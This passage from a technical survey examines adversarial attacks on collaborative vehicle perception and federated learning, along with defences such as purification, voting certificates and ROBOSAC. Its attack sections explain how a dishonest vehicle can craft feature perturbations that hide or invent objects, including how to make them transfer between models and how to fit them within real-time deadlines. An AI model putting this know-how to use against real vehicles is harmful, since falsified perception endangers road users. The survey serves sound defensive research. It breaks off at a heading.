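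TrPB, the transferable version of the attack, relies mainly on five substitute models. For a given scene, it uses each substitute to identify where the ego vehicle's predictions are confident, where they are uncertain, and which objects only the attacker can see. When combining the results, TrPB counts an area as confident only if all five substitutes agree, and it uses a majority vote for uncertain objects that the other vehicles' data support. For doubtful detections and objects that only the attacker sees, a result from one substitute is enough.

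TrPB next uses 30 gradient steps to optimize a single perturbation that works well on average across the five substitutes. The perturbation weakens probable objects in uncertain and hidden areas, strengthens doubtful detections, and creates false objects in empty places near the attacker and far from the ego vehicle. It is designed to leave confident detections intact. No value changes by more than 0.5, and in a test on V2VNet the altered areas covered about 1.8 percent of the map.

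This search takes seconds, so Lin and colleagues also built a fast version, RT-TrPB. A small network learns from TrPB's results to predict the areas directly. A dictionary stores typical pieces of TrPB's perturbations, sorted by type of area, shape and orientation. During the attack, RT-TrPB uses no substitutes or gradients. It predicts the areas, looks up a suitable piece for each one, resizes it and pastes it in.

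The area predictor avoids part of the problem that Tu and colleagues found. Its input consists of summaries, such as the mean and spread of all the numbers at each place on the map, which stay the same if an encoder learns those numbers in a different order. The order still matters for the stored perturbations because they change particular numbers.

For the tests, Lin and colleagues combined two backbones, PointPillars and SECOND, with three fusion methods. Each of the six combinations served once as the victim while the other five were the substitutes. These are the AP scores on OPV2V at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

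| Victim | No attack | Pretend Benign (white-box) | TrPB | RT-TrPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, V2VNet | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| PointPillars, AttFusion | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| PointPillars, F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| SECOND, V2VNet | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| SECOND, AttFusion | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| SECOND, F-Cooper | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

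The white-box attack lowers AP by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.29 for TrPB and 0.26 for RT-TrPB, so an attacker without the victim's model does about half the damage. The gap is much wider with the SECOND backbone, but only because the white-box attack is stronger there. TrPB's damage hardly depends on the backbone, but it does vary with the fusion method. TrPB lowers AP by 0.23 to 0.26 with V2VNet and AttFusion, and by 0.38 or 0.39 with F-Cooper. This may be because F-Cooper keeps the largest value that any vehicle sends for each feature, so the other vehicles' values don't dilute an exaggerated one.

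Pretend Benign isn't always the strongest white-box attack, since it gives up some damage to avoid detection. On PointPillars with V2VNet, PGD left an AP of 0.31, compared with 0.53 for Pretend Benign. The AP under TrPB is therefore 0.34 higher than under PGD, but only 0.12 higher than under Pretend Benign. On SECOND with V2VNet, PGD did less damage, leaving an AP of 0.80 compared with 0.33 for Pretend Benign. PGD doesn't have to avoid detection, so it should not do that much worse, and the 15-step run was probably weak.

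The results on other data are mixed. On V2XSet, a simulated dataset with roadside sensors, AP fell from 0.86 to 0.71 under TrPB, 0.76 under RT-TrPB and 0.56 under the white-box attack. On V2V4Real, which contains real recordings from two cars, RT-TrPB lowered AP from 0.53 to 0.35, almost as low as the 0.32 under the white-box attack.

Lin and colleagues kept the "unseen" victim's weights from the attacker, but the victim's backbone and fusion method each appear in some of the substitute models. A smaller test shows that this overlap helps the attack. Against a defence that compares the vehicles' features, three substitutes that apparently all lacked the victim's backbone lowered AP by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.27 for a mixed set of three and 0.29 for the full set of five. The main comparison also has no run with random noise of the same size in the same areas, so it is unclear how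 much of the damage comes from the design of the perturbation.

### A generator that does the search in advance

Wang and colleagues' attack, HetPoison, replaces the search with a neural network that outputs a perturbation in one pass. The attack is designed only to make the perception system miss objects. The attacker trains the network offline, using its own labeled driving recordings and a frozen model of a collaborative system.

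The generator takes three maps as input: the attacker's own message, the ego vehicle's message, and the largest value that any other vehicle sends at each position. For every number in the attacker's message, it computes a value between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by the budget for that number, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. Training adjusts the generator to lower the perception model's confidence where objects really are. A second network penalises altered maps that don't resemble normal ones.

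Training takes 1,000 updates, which take 6 to 16 minutes on a graphics card. On HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, training on as few as 100 recorded frames gave practically the same result as using the full training set. The attacker therefore needs very little data, provided it has a suitable model to train on.

What the results mean depends on how suitable that model is. In the setting that Wang and colleagues call matched, the attacker trains on a frozen copy of the victim, so it has white-box knowledge but uses it before the drive rather than during it. In their transfer setting, the attacker trains on a different system. The table gives AP on simulated data at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and ε = 1.0. Ranges cover the different systems used as substitutes.

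| Victim | No attack | White-box search, 500 steps | Generator trained on the victim | Generator trained on another system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.155–0.204 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.136 | 0.063 | 0.072–0.126 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.800 | 0.709 | 0.847–0.863 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.062 | 0.128 | 0.564–0.800 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.369 | 0.768 | not tested |
| V2VAM | 0.957 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.394–0.808 |
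| CoAlign | 0.946 | not tested | 0.652 | 0.914–0.935 |
| AttFusion | 0.938 | not tested | 0.670 | 0.915–0.932 |

When the generator trains on the victim, it does more damage than the 500-step search on HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, and less on three other systems. It does better on the first three because it also disturbs the cells around each object, which the search leaves alone. At the larger budget of ε = 1.5, the search does more damage on HEAL and STAMP. The generator fails most clearly on GenComm, where the receiver uses a diffusion model to rebuild each feature map from a short message. The model draws fresh random noise every time, and the generator's single pass can't adjust to noise it hasn't seen.

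Counting individual objects reveals effects that an AP score hides. On HEAL, the generator removed 76 percent of the objects that the ego vehicle would otherwise have detected, compared with 55 percent for the search. The generator removed 39 percent of the objects that only the ego vehicle's own LiDAR had seen, so a false message can also make a car miss objects that its own sensor picked up. On UniTrans, false detections rose from 5 to 55 per frame at ε = 1.0, although the attack isn't designed to cause them. Testers would miss this increase if they counted only the errors that an attacker intended.

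Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on V2X-Real, a dataset of real recordings. In one configuration, silencing the attacker lowered AP on HEAL only from 0.744 to 0.743, so its data contributed almost nothing. Attacking through the same channel with the generator, which was trained on HEAL itself, lowered AP to 0.290.

### How far the generator transfers

In the last column of the table, a generator trained on another system does about as much damage to HEAL and STAMP as one trained on the victim. Two of the substitute generators had slightly lower averages on HEAL than HEAL's own generator, though the results for one of them varied widely between training runs.

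But HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling use the same design for fusion and detection, and differ in how they translate features between vehicles before those stages. An attacker that trains on one of them therefore already knows a good deal about the others. UniTrans has a transformer, a network that combines information across the whole map, between the received message and the fusion step. Generators trained on the other systems lowered its AP only to between 0.564 and 0.800. Training one generator on HEAL and STAMP together gave 0.603, between the results for each alone, so adding more substitutes of a similar kind doesn't make up for lacking one that resembles the victim.

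CoAlign, AttFusion and V2VAM are a better test of what Tu and colleagues predicted, because in each model all vehicles run the same encoder and don't translate features into a common format. Of the six attacks trained on one model and used on another, four left AP within about 0.03 of the clean score. In one damaging case, a generator trained on AttFusion lowered AP on V2VAM from 0.957 to 0.394. Attacks usually fail to transfer between these models, but a developer can't count on that for a particular pair.

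CodeFilling resists for another reason, which is that rounding the features to its codebook removes most of a perturbation made for another system. Wang and colleagues tested this with perturbations from the HEAL and STAMP generators. Adding them before the rounding left AP at about 0.85, while adding them after it lowered AP to 0.387 and 0.409. An attacker couldn't do the latter, because participants can send only codebook entries, but the result shows that the rounding protects CodeFilling from these perturbations.

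Copying a finished perturbation from one model to another, as SOMBRA does, is generally less effective than transferring a generator. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on CodeFilling with the 500-step search and sent them to HEAL in the same frames, which left HEAL's AP at 0.568. A generator trained on CodeFilling lowered it to 0.158. However, copying did slightly more damage than the generator in the V2X-Real configuration with two LiDAR types.

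A generator can also remain effective when the attacker's sensor changes. Wang and colleagues trained a generator on HEAL for an attacker with a camera, then used it unchanged for an attacker with a LiDAR encoder. AP fell from 0.915 to 0.104. HEAL trains every new encoder to produce features in a common format, so the perturbation still works when the encoder changes. A common format for sharing features across brands would remove the main obstacle to transfer attacks.

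Transferring the attack from simulation to real recordings was much harder. Only GenComm could be tested this way, because its messages have the same format in both datasets. The generator trained on simulated data lowered AP on the real LiDAR data from 0.771 to 0.744, while one trained on the real data lowered it to 0.153. An attacker would therefore probably need recordings from the kind of traffic and sensors it wants to attack.

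### The attacker's time limit

Vehicles that exchange features 10 to 20 times a second leave an attacker 50 to 100 milliseconds per frame. Within that time, it also has to encode its own scan and send the result. These are the times for computing the perturbation alone:

| Attack | Errors sought | Time per frame | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrPB | Missed and invented objects | 2.4–5.7 s | Desktop graphics card |
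| RT-TrPB | Missed and invented objects | 40–56 ms | Desktop graphics card |
| White-box search, 500 steps | Missed objects | 2.3–41.4 s | Embedded vehicle computer |
| HetPoison's generator | Missed objects | 2–18 ms | Embedded vehicle computer |

RT-TrPB finishes within 100 milliseconds but not reliably within 50, and a car's computer may well be slower than the graphics card in Lin and colleagues' tests. HetPoison's generator is well within both limits, taking 2 milliseconds on every system that translates between encoders and 18 on V2VAM.

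Wang and colleagues also count the time for fusion and detection. On UniTrans, one gradient step takes 81 milliseconds and these later stages take 42, so the total of 123 milliseconds misses a 100-millisecond deadline. This count is strict, because the receiver does fusion and detection after the attacker has sent its message.

An attacker with no time to compute anything can send the same perturbation in every frame. Wang and colleagues fitted one such perturbation for each victim, using 80 training frames. It left an AP of 0.634 on HEAL and 0.589 on STAMP. This was more damaging than random noise but far less damaging than the generator, which left 0.200 and 0.063, so most of the generator's effect depends on the current scene.

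Speed doesn't help with the other timing problem, that the attacker may have only the other vehicles' previous messages when it sends its own. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a perturbation aimed at its old position may miss. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing the whole perturbation on one frame and applying it to the next, with these AP scores:

| Victim | Generator, current frame | Generator, one frame late | 50-step search, current frame | 50-step search, one frame late |
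|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.372 | 0.471 |
| STAMP | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.217 | 0.329 |
| CodeFilling | 0.707 | 0.711 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| GenComm | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.706 |

The delay weakens the generator's attack by less than 0.01 AP and the search's by between 0.03 and 0.11. On the first three systems, the search disturbs only the exact locations where the objects were, while the generator also covers their surroundings and can tolerate a small shift. The generator's advantage on HEAL and STAMP therefore grows under realistic timing, and a tester who gives the search the current frame will underestimate that advantage in real driving.

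The generator is almost as effective without the other vehicles' messages. Wang and colleagues trained a version that received only the attacker's own features, and AP was 0.201 on HEAL, 0.058 on STAMP and 0.707 on CodeFilling, all within 0.004 of the results with full input. The ego vehicle's features still set the size limit in this test. When the researchers set that limit using features five frames old, AP on HEAL rose only to 0.217.

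RT-TrPB depends much more on access to the exchanged features. Lin and colleagues tested it on PointPillars with V2VNet, again with the defence that compares features. When the attacker had the exchanged features, the attack lowered AP by 0.30 and got past the defence 98 percent of the time. When the attacker had only its own features and the vehicles' relative positions, the attack lowered AP by 0.09 and got past the defence 37 percent of the time. Several attackers that pooled their features regained most of the lost effect, lowering AP by 0.26.

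The two attacks probably differ here because they have different goals. HetPoison's generator can suppress every object visible in its own message, regardless of who else sees it. RT-TrPB selects targets based on what the ego vehicle can and can't verify, which the attacker has to guess without the ego vehicle's features. The defence also accounts for much of the smaller drop in AP, because it discarded the attacker's data in 63 percent of cases.

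## Defending by reconstructing the combined features

A receiver can use the way honest participants' data are normally related to repair the data it receives, without excluding any participant. Suppose four participants measure the same quantity, whose true value is 1. Three send 1, while the fourth flips the sign of its value, multiplies it by 10 and sends −10. Honest values are always equal in this example, so the receiver looks for one value to replace all four.

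The receiver could choose the value with the smallest total squared distance from the received values. This projects them onto the set where all values are equal and gives the mean, (1 + 1 + 1 − 10) / 4 = −1.75, which has the wrong sign. It could instead minimise the total unsquared distance, which gives the median, 1. The total distance is 11 at the median and 16.5 at the mean. If the fourth participant sends −1,000 instead of −10, the mean falls to −249.25 and the median is still 1.

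### Why projection lets the attack through

Real participants send different features, but honest features still follow patterns. When someone walks, for instance, their phone and watch accelerometers both register the movement. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, can learn such patterns. Because of the narrow layer, it reproduces lists of features well only if they resemble its training data. The lists it reproduces unchanged, described here as plausible, form what researchers call a manifold. Manifold projection passes the received features through the autoencoder and gives the output to the classifier.

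Liu and colleagues show what goes wrong in the linear case, where the plausible lists form a flat subspace and $P$ projects onto it. If $m^*$ is the list of true features and $e$ the attackers' perturbation, the result is

$$P(m^* + e) = m^* + Pe$$

Projection removes only the part of $e$ outside the subspace, and the part that remains grows in proportion to the perturbation. In the example above, $e$ is (0, 0, 0, −11) and $Pe$ is −2.75 for each participant, so projection spreads the attacker's error over the honest values.

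Feature flipping exploits this weakness. Its perturbation is a negative multiple of the attacker's own true features, so part of it points in the opposite direction to $m^*$. That part lies in the subspace, so projection keeps it.

### Finding the features that few participants contradict

Feature purification, the defence in *CoPur*, also uses the fact that only a few participants are dishonest. The perturbation is therefore zero in most participants' blocks of the combined list. Let $m_i$ be the features that participant $i$ sends, $z$ a candidate for the true list, $z_i$ the candidate's block for participant $i$, and $R$ the autoencoder. Ω is the set of participants that sent anything. Ideally the receiver would solve

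$$\min_z\ \#\{i \in \Omega : z_i \neq m_i\} \qquad \text{subject to } R(z) = z$$

The solution is the plausible list that disagrees with the fewest participants. This problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in general. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the count with a sum of distances:

$$\min_z\ \sum_{i \in \Omega} \|m_i - z_i\|_2 \qquad \text{subject to } R(z) = z$$

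The distances are not squared, for the same reason that the median beat the mean. A real autoencoder also never reproduces its input perfectly, so the final version allows a total reconstruction error of up to δ:

$$\sum_{i} \big\|[R(z) - z]_i\big\|_2 \le \delta$$

A silent participant adds nothing to the sum of distances but still has a block in $z$, so the solution fills in features that the participant might have sent.

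Before deployment, the fusion centre trains the autoencoder on clean features and then trains its classifier on the autoencoder's output. According to *Supplemental Material for CoPur*, it then takes these steps for every prediction:

1. It searches among the autoencoder's outputs for a list close to the received features, using up to 100 steps of gradient descent.
2. Starting from that list, it minimises the sum of distances plus 1,000 times the reconstruction error. Ten steps are enough, because the starting point is already close.
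3. It passes the result through the autoencoder once more and gives the output to the classifier.

The supplement compares the two defences under feature flipping with an amplification of 10. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Test | Projection | Purification |
|---|---|---|
| ExtraSensory, no attack | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 85.7 ± 0.4 |
| ExtraSensory, time of day flips | 75.0 ± 4.4 | 82.6 ± 2.7 |
| Same, with phone accelerometer and audio silent | 68.8 ± 8.2 | 80.1 ± 4.0 |
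| NUS-WIDE, fourth participant flips | 64.3 ± 11.1 | 82.1 ± 0.7 |
| Same, with first participant silent | 52.1 ± 16.7 | 74.1 ± 2.3 |

Without an attack, projection is at least as good as purification, so a developer who tested only on clean data would have no reason to choose purification, which is slower. Both beat the undefended system's 83.5 percent, probably because the autoencoder filters out some sensor noise. Under attack, purification is better in every row, and its results vary much less between training runs. On NUS-WIDE, projection does no better than no defence.

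### The conditions in the theorems

The guarantee rests on a simple comparison. Take the true list and any other plausible list, and let $v$ be the difference between them. If the receiver moves its candidate from the true list to the other one, its distance from each honest participant's message grows from zero to $\|v_i\|$. Its distance from a dishonest participant's message can shrink, but by no more than $\|v_i\|$. The true list therefore has the smaller total whenever

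$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|v_i\|_2 \;>\; \sum_{i\ \text{dishonest}} \|v_i\|_2$$

Theorem 2 in *CoPur* applies this to a perfect autoencoder. If the inequality holds for every pair of plausible lists and every choice of $q$ dishonest participants, then the true features are the only solution, whether the receiver counts disagreements or sums distances. This is true whatever the $q$ participants send or know, so it covers both white-box and blind attackers.

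Theorem 4 allows for an imperfect autoencoder. The honest sum must now exceed the dishonest sum by more than 2δ for every pair of lists more than some distance Δ apart. The autoencoder's final output is then within Δ of what it would have been for the true features. A better autoencoder has a smaller δ, which makes the condition easier to meet.

Neither theorem certifies the accuracies in the table. A feature error smaller than Δ can still change a prediction if the classifier is close to its decision boundary. Liu and colleagues suggest addressing this with randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a vote among the predictions. Smoothing usually changed robust accuracy by less than a percentage point, so they reported the results without it. The theorems also describe the exact minimum, while the algorithm takes about 110 gradient steps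 on a problem that may have several local minima.

### How many dishonest participants a system can tolerate

If all participants hold the same information, every block of $v$ is the same, and the honest sum is larger whenever honest participants outnumber attackers. Purification then tolerates any number of attackers below half but fails at exactly half. If two of the four participants in the opening example send −10, every value from −10 to 1 has the same total distance of 22, so the receiver cannot choose between them.

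The limit is lower when participants hold different information. Suppose three participants measure one quantity and three others measure an unrelated one. The receiver can correct one false value, because two honest participants contradict it. But two attackers who measure the same quantity outvote the only honest participant measuring it, although they are only a third of all participants. The other three can't help, because their quantity is unrelated.

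If only one participant observes the deciding fact, the system cannot tolerate an attack by that participant. Two plausible feature lists may differ only in that participant's block, so the honest participants' blocks add nothing to the difference between them. The attacker can send the features of the other situation, and the receiver gets a plausible list with nothing to repair. For example, if only one car can see behind a truck, the receiver cannot correct this attack by that car, however good its autoencoder is.

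### The leverage constant

The condition in Theorem 2 covers every pair of plausible lists, which is far too many to check one by one. Liu and colleagues propose a single number to summarise it for autoencoders whose last layer is linear. Such a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so every difference $v$ has the form $Wu$ for some $u$. The leverage constant is the smallest share of the total that the honest participants can end up with:

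$$c_q = \min_{\text{choice of } q \text{ attackers}}\ \min_{u \neq 0}\ \frac{\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|[Wu]_i\|_2}{\sum_{i} \|[Wu]_i\|_2}$$

Purification can correct any $q$ attackers if $c_q$ is above 0.5. If ten participants hold the same information and one is an attacker, the honest participants hold 0.9 of the total. For the six participants with two quantities, $c_1$ is 2/3 and $c_2$ is 1/3.

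There are only 120 ways to choose three attackers from ten sensors, but finding the worst $u$ for each choice is hard because the ratio can have many local minima and a search may miss the lowest. An algorithm exists for the simpler problem where each participant sends one number, but *Supplemental Material for CoPur* describes its complexity as very high and leaves the extension to blocks for future work. *CoPur* calculates the constant only for extreme cases such as identical participants.

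The constant can also be too pessimistic, because $W$ may allow differences that never occur between plausible lists. If the second-to-last layer is as wide as the full list of features, $W$ can normally produce any list, and the constant is 0 even for one attacker.

Counting dimensions gives a rough upper limit, without any search, on the number of attackers for which the condition in Theorem 2 can hold. The ExtraSensory autoencoder compresses 320 features, 32 per participant, into 150 numbers. Four participants together send only 128 features. If the decoder uses all 150 dimensions, it can therefore output pairs of lists that agree on those four participants and differ only on the other six. Three attackers among those six could account for at least half of the difference, so the condition can hold for at most two attackers. On NUS-WIDE, where four participants send 60 features each, the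 same calculation gives a limit of zero. Real data probably occupy far fewer dimensions than the decoder can produce, which would explain why purification works well in both experiments without this guarantee.

A tester can look for violations by taking many pairs of clean recordings with different labels and computing how much of the difference within each pair lies in each participant's block. If one block holds half or more of the difference, that participant could defeat purification for that pair. Finding one such pair is enough to reject a claim that the system can correct any single attacker, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

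### What happens as attackers are added

Liu and colleagues measured the limit on ExtraSensory by adding flipping participants one by one from the end of their list, with an amplification of 10. Accuracy with purification stayed very high when participants 8 to 10 (phone state, surroundings and time of day) attacked together. It clearly dropped when participant 7 (audio) joined them, but was still far higher than with the other defences. Adversarial training lost much of its accuracy with more than two attackers.

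Four attacked sensors out of ten is less than half, so the drop shows that the ten sensors don't hold the same information. It doesn't show that the system can safely tolerate any three attacked sensors, because the two accelerometers and the gyroscope were not attacked.

Purification did much worse in the CIFAR-10 tests by Dhasade and colleagues, where flipped logits reduced accuracy almost to chance. The researchers attribute this to the method's sensitivity to the magnitude of its inputs, although in theory magnitude shouldn't matter if the condition holds. The search may have stopped too early. The gradient of an unsquared distance is the same size at any distance, so a search that starts at the received features needs more steps as the amplification grows.

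In a simulation, the true features are known, so a tester can tell why a reconstruction failed. If the quantity being minimised is lower at the true features than at the solution found, the search missed the minimum and may need more steps. If it is higher at the true features, the patterns in the data are too weak to identify the attackers.

### The time purification takes

*Supplemental Material for CoPur* reports a testing time of a few seconds per sample on a server with Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics cards. That is fast enough for an app that picks music, but not for a vehicle, which has only 50 to 100 milliseconds to process each frame. In three seconds, a vehicle receives 30 to 60 frames and travels about 42 metres at 50 km/h.

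Purification could probably run faster than the published time. Three seconds for 110 steps is about 27 milliseconds per step, which is long for such a small network, so much of it may be software overhead. But the steps have to run one after another, so each could take at most 0.9 milliseconds if purification is to finish within 100 milliseconds. A vehicle's feature map also has around 140,000 locations instead of 320 numbers, and these experiments don't show that purification works on such maps.

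### Randomised ablation

Randomised ablation uses voting instead of searching for the true features. The receiver predicts many times, each time from a random group of participants, and takes the most common answer. An attacker can influence only the votes of groups that include it. Liu and colleagues adapted the method from one that hides random pixels in images. They used groups of four sensors on ExtraSensory and groups of two participants on NUS-WIDE.

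The method comes with a certificate, which is a guarantee that one particular prediction won't change if up to a given number of participants lie. A certificate doesn't establish that the prediction is right. If $N$ participants include $q$ attackers and each group has $s$ members, the share of groups without an attacker is

$$\binom{N-q}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

In the worst case, every other group switches to the runner-up. The attackers then gain twice the affected share of the votes, once by taking votes from the winner and once by giving them to its rival. The original lead has to be larger than that. It can't exceed 100 percent, so a certificate is possible only if more than half of the groups are free of attackers. For ten participants, these are the percentages of such groups:

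| Sensors per group | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 62 | 47 | 33 |
| 4 | 60 | 33 | 17 | 7 |

Small groups tolerate more attackers, but each vote uses less information. On ExtraSensory, where groups had four members, a certificate can cover at most one attacker, and only if more than 90 percent of the groups agreed on the answer before the attack. On NUS-WIDE, where groups had two members out of four, exactly half of the groups contain a given attacker, so no certificate is possible. Liu and colleagues tuned these group sizes for their comparison, and certificates covering more attackers would have required smaller groups.

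For images, the certificate is also probabilistic, since the receiver can't try every group of pixels and has to estimate the votes from a sample. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024) give a sample size of up to 100,000 groups per prediction in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*. Ten participants form only 210 groups of four, so a fusion centre could evaluate all of them and get a certificate without sampling error.

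Dhasade and colleagues tried a variant that drops only four of the 17 participants at random from each vote and averages the rest. Four of the 17 are dishonest, and the chance of dropping exactly those four is 1 in 2,380, so nearly every vote still includes at least one attacker, and usually about three. On CIFAR-100, under the most damaging of five attacks, the variant raised accuracy only to 49.1 percent, from 44.5 percent with plain averaging. A tester should therefore check the group size before treating a result for "randomised ablation" as evidence about the method in general.

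### Feature partition aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd give every feature to exactly one of several small models, and the models vote. In a collaborative system, each participant could have its own model, so a dishonest participant would control at most one vote.

The certificate follows from counting votes, without probabilities. Each changed vote reduces the winner's lead by two, so the number of tolerated attackers is half the lead, rounded down. If ten sensor models vote 8 to 2 for "sitting", three attackers can at most produce a 5–5 tie. The certificate is therefore 3 if ties go to "sitting" and 2 if they don't. The receiver has to run only ten models.

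When there are more than two classes, a second round of voting can enlarge the certificate. The first round selects the two leading classes, and in the second each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In an example from the paper, two of four models vote for class 0, one for class 1 and one for class 2. A plurality vote has a certificate of 0. In a run-off between classes 0 and 1, the model that voted for class 2 scores class 0 higher, so class 0 wins 3–1 with a certificate of 1. A run-off changes nothing in the phone-and-watch case, which has only two classes.

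Unlike randomised ablation, the certificate also covers tampering during training. This matters in vertical federated learning, where an outside organisation could falsify its part of every training example. If the models train separately, its false data affect only its own model. A participant that falsifies data both in training and in use still counts as one corrupted participant. The certificate wouldn't cover *CoPur*'s encoders without changes, because they train jointly through the fusion centre, so false training data from one participant could affect the others.

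The published tests use image pixels and columns of tables as features, not devices. Each certificate in this table is a median over all test cases, with wrong predictions counted as having no certificate:

| Dataset | Features | Models | Partition: features tolerated | Randomised ablation: features tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 1,024 | 115 | 13 | 10 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 60 | 12 | 10 |
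| Weather (temperatures) | 128 | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Ames (house prices) | 352 | 21 | 3 | 1 |

In the worst case, each altered feature belongs to a different model, so the median certificates cover between 11 and 20 percent of the models. For a system of ten devices, this share is more informative than the number of pixels, and it is well below half. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 62.4 percent at this setting and 75.0 percent at a setting with a median certificate of 10 pixels. Certifying a prediction took 7 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomised ablation.

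Splitting the features can lower accuracy, because no model can use combinations of features that belong to different models. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so many models can each get a fair sample of an image, but sensors can't be divided up this way. A model that receives only the time of day will often be wrong about whether someone is sitting, and each wrong vote cancels a correct one even without an attacker. The designer could group weak sensors under a shared model, but then one compromised sensor controls the group's vote.

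### Trimming extreme votes

Dhasade and colleagues also derived guarantees for their setting, in which participants send class probabilities instead of features. They assume that fewer than half of the participants are dishonest, though not necessarily the same ones for each prediction. For each class, the receiver takes a trimmed mean, which discards the $q$ lowest and $q$ highest probabilities and averages the rest.

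A trimmed mean stays close to the average that the honest system would have produced, but being close isn't always enough. If the true average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), an estimate of (0.49, 0.50, 0.01) is very accurate and still gives the wrong class. The guarantee therefore depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest average probabilities without an attack. It also depends on how much the participants disagree. Let σ be the standard deviation of their honest probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. The prediction can't change if

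$$\text{margin} > 2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa N}{N-q}} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{N-q}}\right)\sigma, \qquad \kappa = \frac{6q}{N-2q}\left(1 + \frac{q}{N-2q}\right)$$

With 17 participants, the margin must exceed 1.8σ for one attacker, 5.6σ for four and 59σ for eight. The theorem covers any number of attackers below half the participants, but near half, the theorem applies only when the honest participants agree almost perfectly.

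The formula can considerably understate robustness. Suppose 15 of 17 honest participants would give "sitting" a probability of 0.9 and two would give it 0.1. The margin is 0.61 and σ is 0.26, so the theorem guarantees the answer against only one attacker. With two classes, the worst case is easy to calculate directly by changing some of the 0.9s to 0 and trimming. If the receiver trims as many values from each end as there are attackers, it still answers "sitting" with six attackers but fails with seven. A tester who has the individual probabilities should use this calculation instead of the formula.

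The same study replaces the plain average with a learned one. One small network processes each participant's probabilities, the receiver averages the results, and another network turns the average into a prediction. Training uses the ordinary average and includes attacks on randomly chosen participants, while the deployed system uses a trimmed average. The guarantee has the same form as before, multiplied by a factor that reflects how strongly the two networks can magnify a change in their input. Getting a usable number from it requires measuring or bounding that factor for the trained networks.

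On CIFAR-100 with four attackers, the learned system without either protection scored 47.4 percent under the worst of five attacks. Trimming alone raised this to 67.0 percent, training against attacks alone to 65.1 percent, and using both to 68.0 percent. Trimming alone therefore gave most of the benefit without training against attacks, which took about an hour and a half instead of under two minutes. On CIFAR-10, trimming alone added only one point, while using both raised accuracy from 46.0 to 51.4 percent.

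Trimming requires each feature value to mean the same thing for every participant. It could work on aligned maps from vehicles that share an encoder, but not on features from a microphone and a compass. It also discards correct data that only a minority of participants have. If one car detects a pedestrian behind a truck and the other cars detect nothing there, the receiver discards that car's high value first. A majority vote would also remove the pedestrian. Purification can keep the pedestrian because a scene that only one car can see may still be plausible, but for the same reason it would also keep a fake pedestrian reported by that car.

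## Defending by comparing participants with one another

A vehicle can't wait several seconds for purification to repair a message. Most defences for vehicles take the simpler approach of looking for dishonest participants and ignoring them. They use a consistency check, in which the receiver makes one prediction with a participant's data and one without, and drops the participant if the two predictions differ too much.

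Honest data also change the prediction, because participants share data to show the ego vehicle what it can't see. Jaccard similarity compares two results by dividing the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes in both results together. Suppose the ego vehicle detects ten cars by itself. If an attacker hides two of them, eight of the ten boxes match, and the similarity is 0.8. If an honest participant across the junction adds fifteen cars that the ego vehicle can't see, ten of the 25 boxes match, and the similarity is 0.4. A check that used only this similarity would drop the honest participant before the attacker.

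### Drawing subsets until one agrees

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, adapted an old statistical method called RANSAC, which fits a model to data with outliers by trying small random samples. Their version, ROBOSAC, takes these steps in each frame:

1. The ego vehicle makes a prediction from its own data.
2. It draws $s$ of the other participants at random and makes a joint prediction with their features.
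3. If the joint boxes differ from its own by no more than a threshold, it uses the joint prediction.
4. Otherwise it draws again. After $N$ failed draws, it falls back on its own prediction.

ROBOSAC only works if the ego vehicle's own data are sound and an attack changes the detected bounding boxes a lot. In its basic form, it also requires the share of dishonest participants as an input, because the number of random samples of participants it draws depends on that share.

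Suppose $k$ of the $S$ other participants are dishonest. The share of subsets without an attacker is

$$q = \binom{S-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{S}{s}$$

The chance that $N$ independent draws all contain an attacker is $(1-q)^N$. To find at least one clean subset with probability $P$, the receiver therefore needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

With five participants, one attacker and subsets of two, six of the ten possible pairs are clean, so $q$ is 0.6. The probability that five draws all fail is 0.4⁵, or 1.02 percent, which is slightly too high for a target of 99 percent confidence. A sixth draw lowers it to 0.4 percent, which meets the target.

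Li and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which treats each pick within a subset as independent. For subsets of two, it gives 0.8² = 0.64 instead of 0.6, and five draws instead of six. The error grows with the size of the subset. Only one of the five possible subsets of four is clean, so $q$ is 0.2, but the approximation gives 0.41 and a budget of nine draws. The true chance of success within nine draws is 87 percent rather than the intended 99. In the experiment, ROBOSAC reached agreement within nine draws in 89 percent of frames, which is close to the exact result, so the exact formula is the better one to use.

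A receiver can also avoid drawing the same subset twice. Four of the ten pairs contain the attacker, so any five different pairs include at least one without it.

### What ROBOSAC recovers, and how fast

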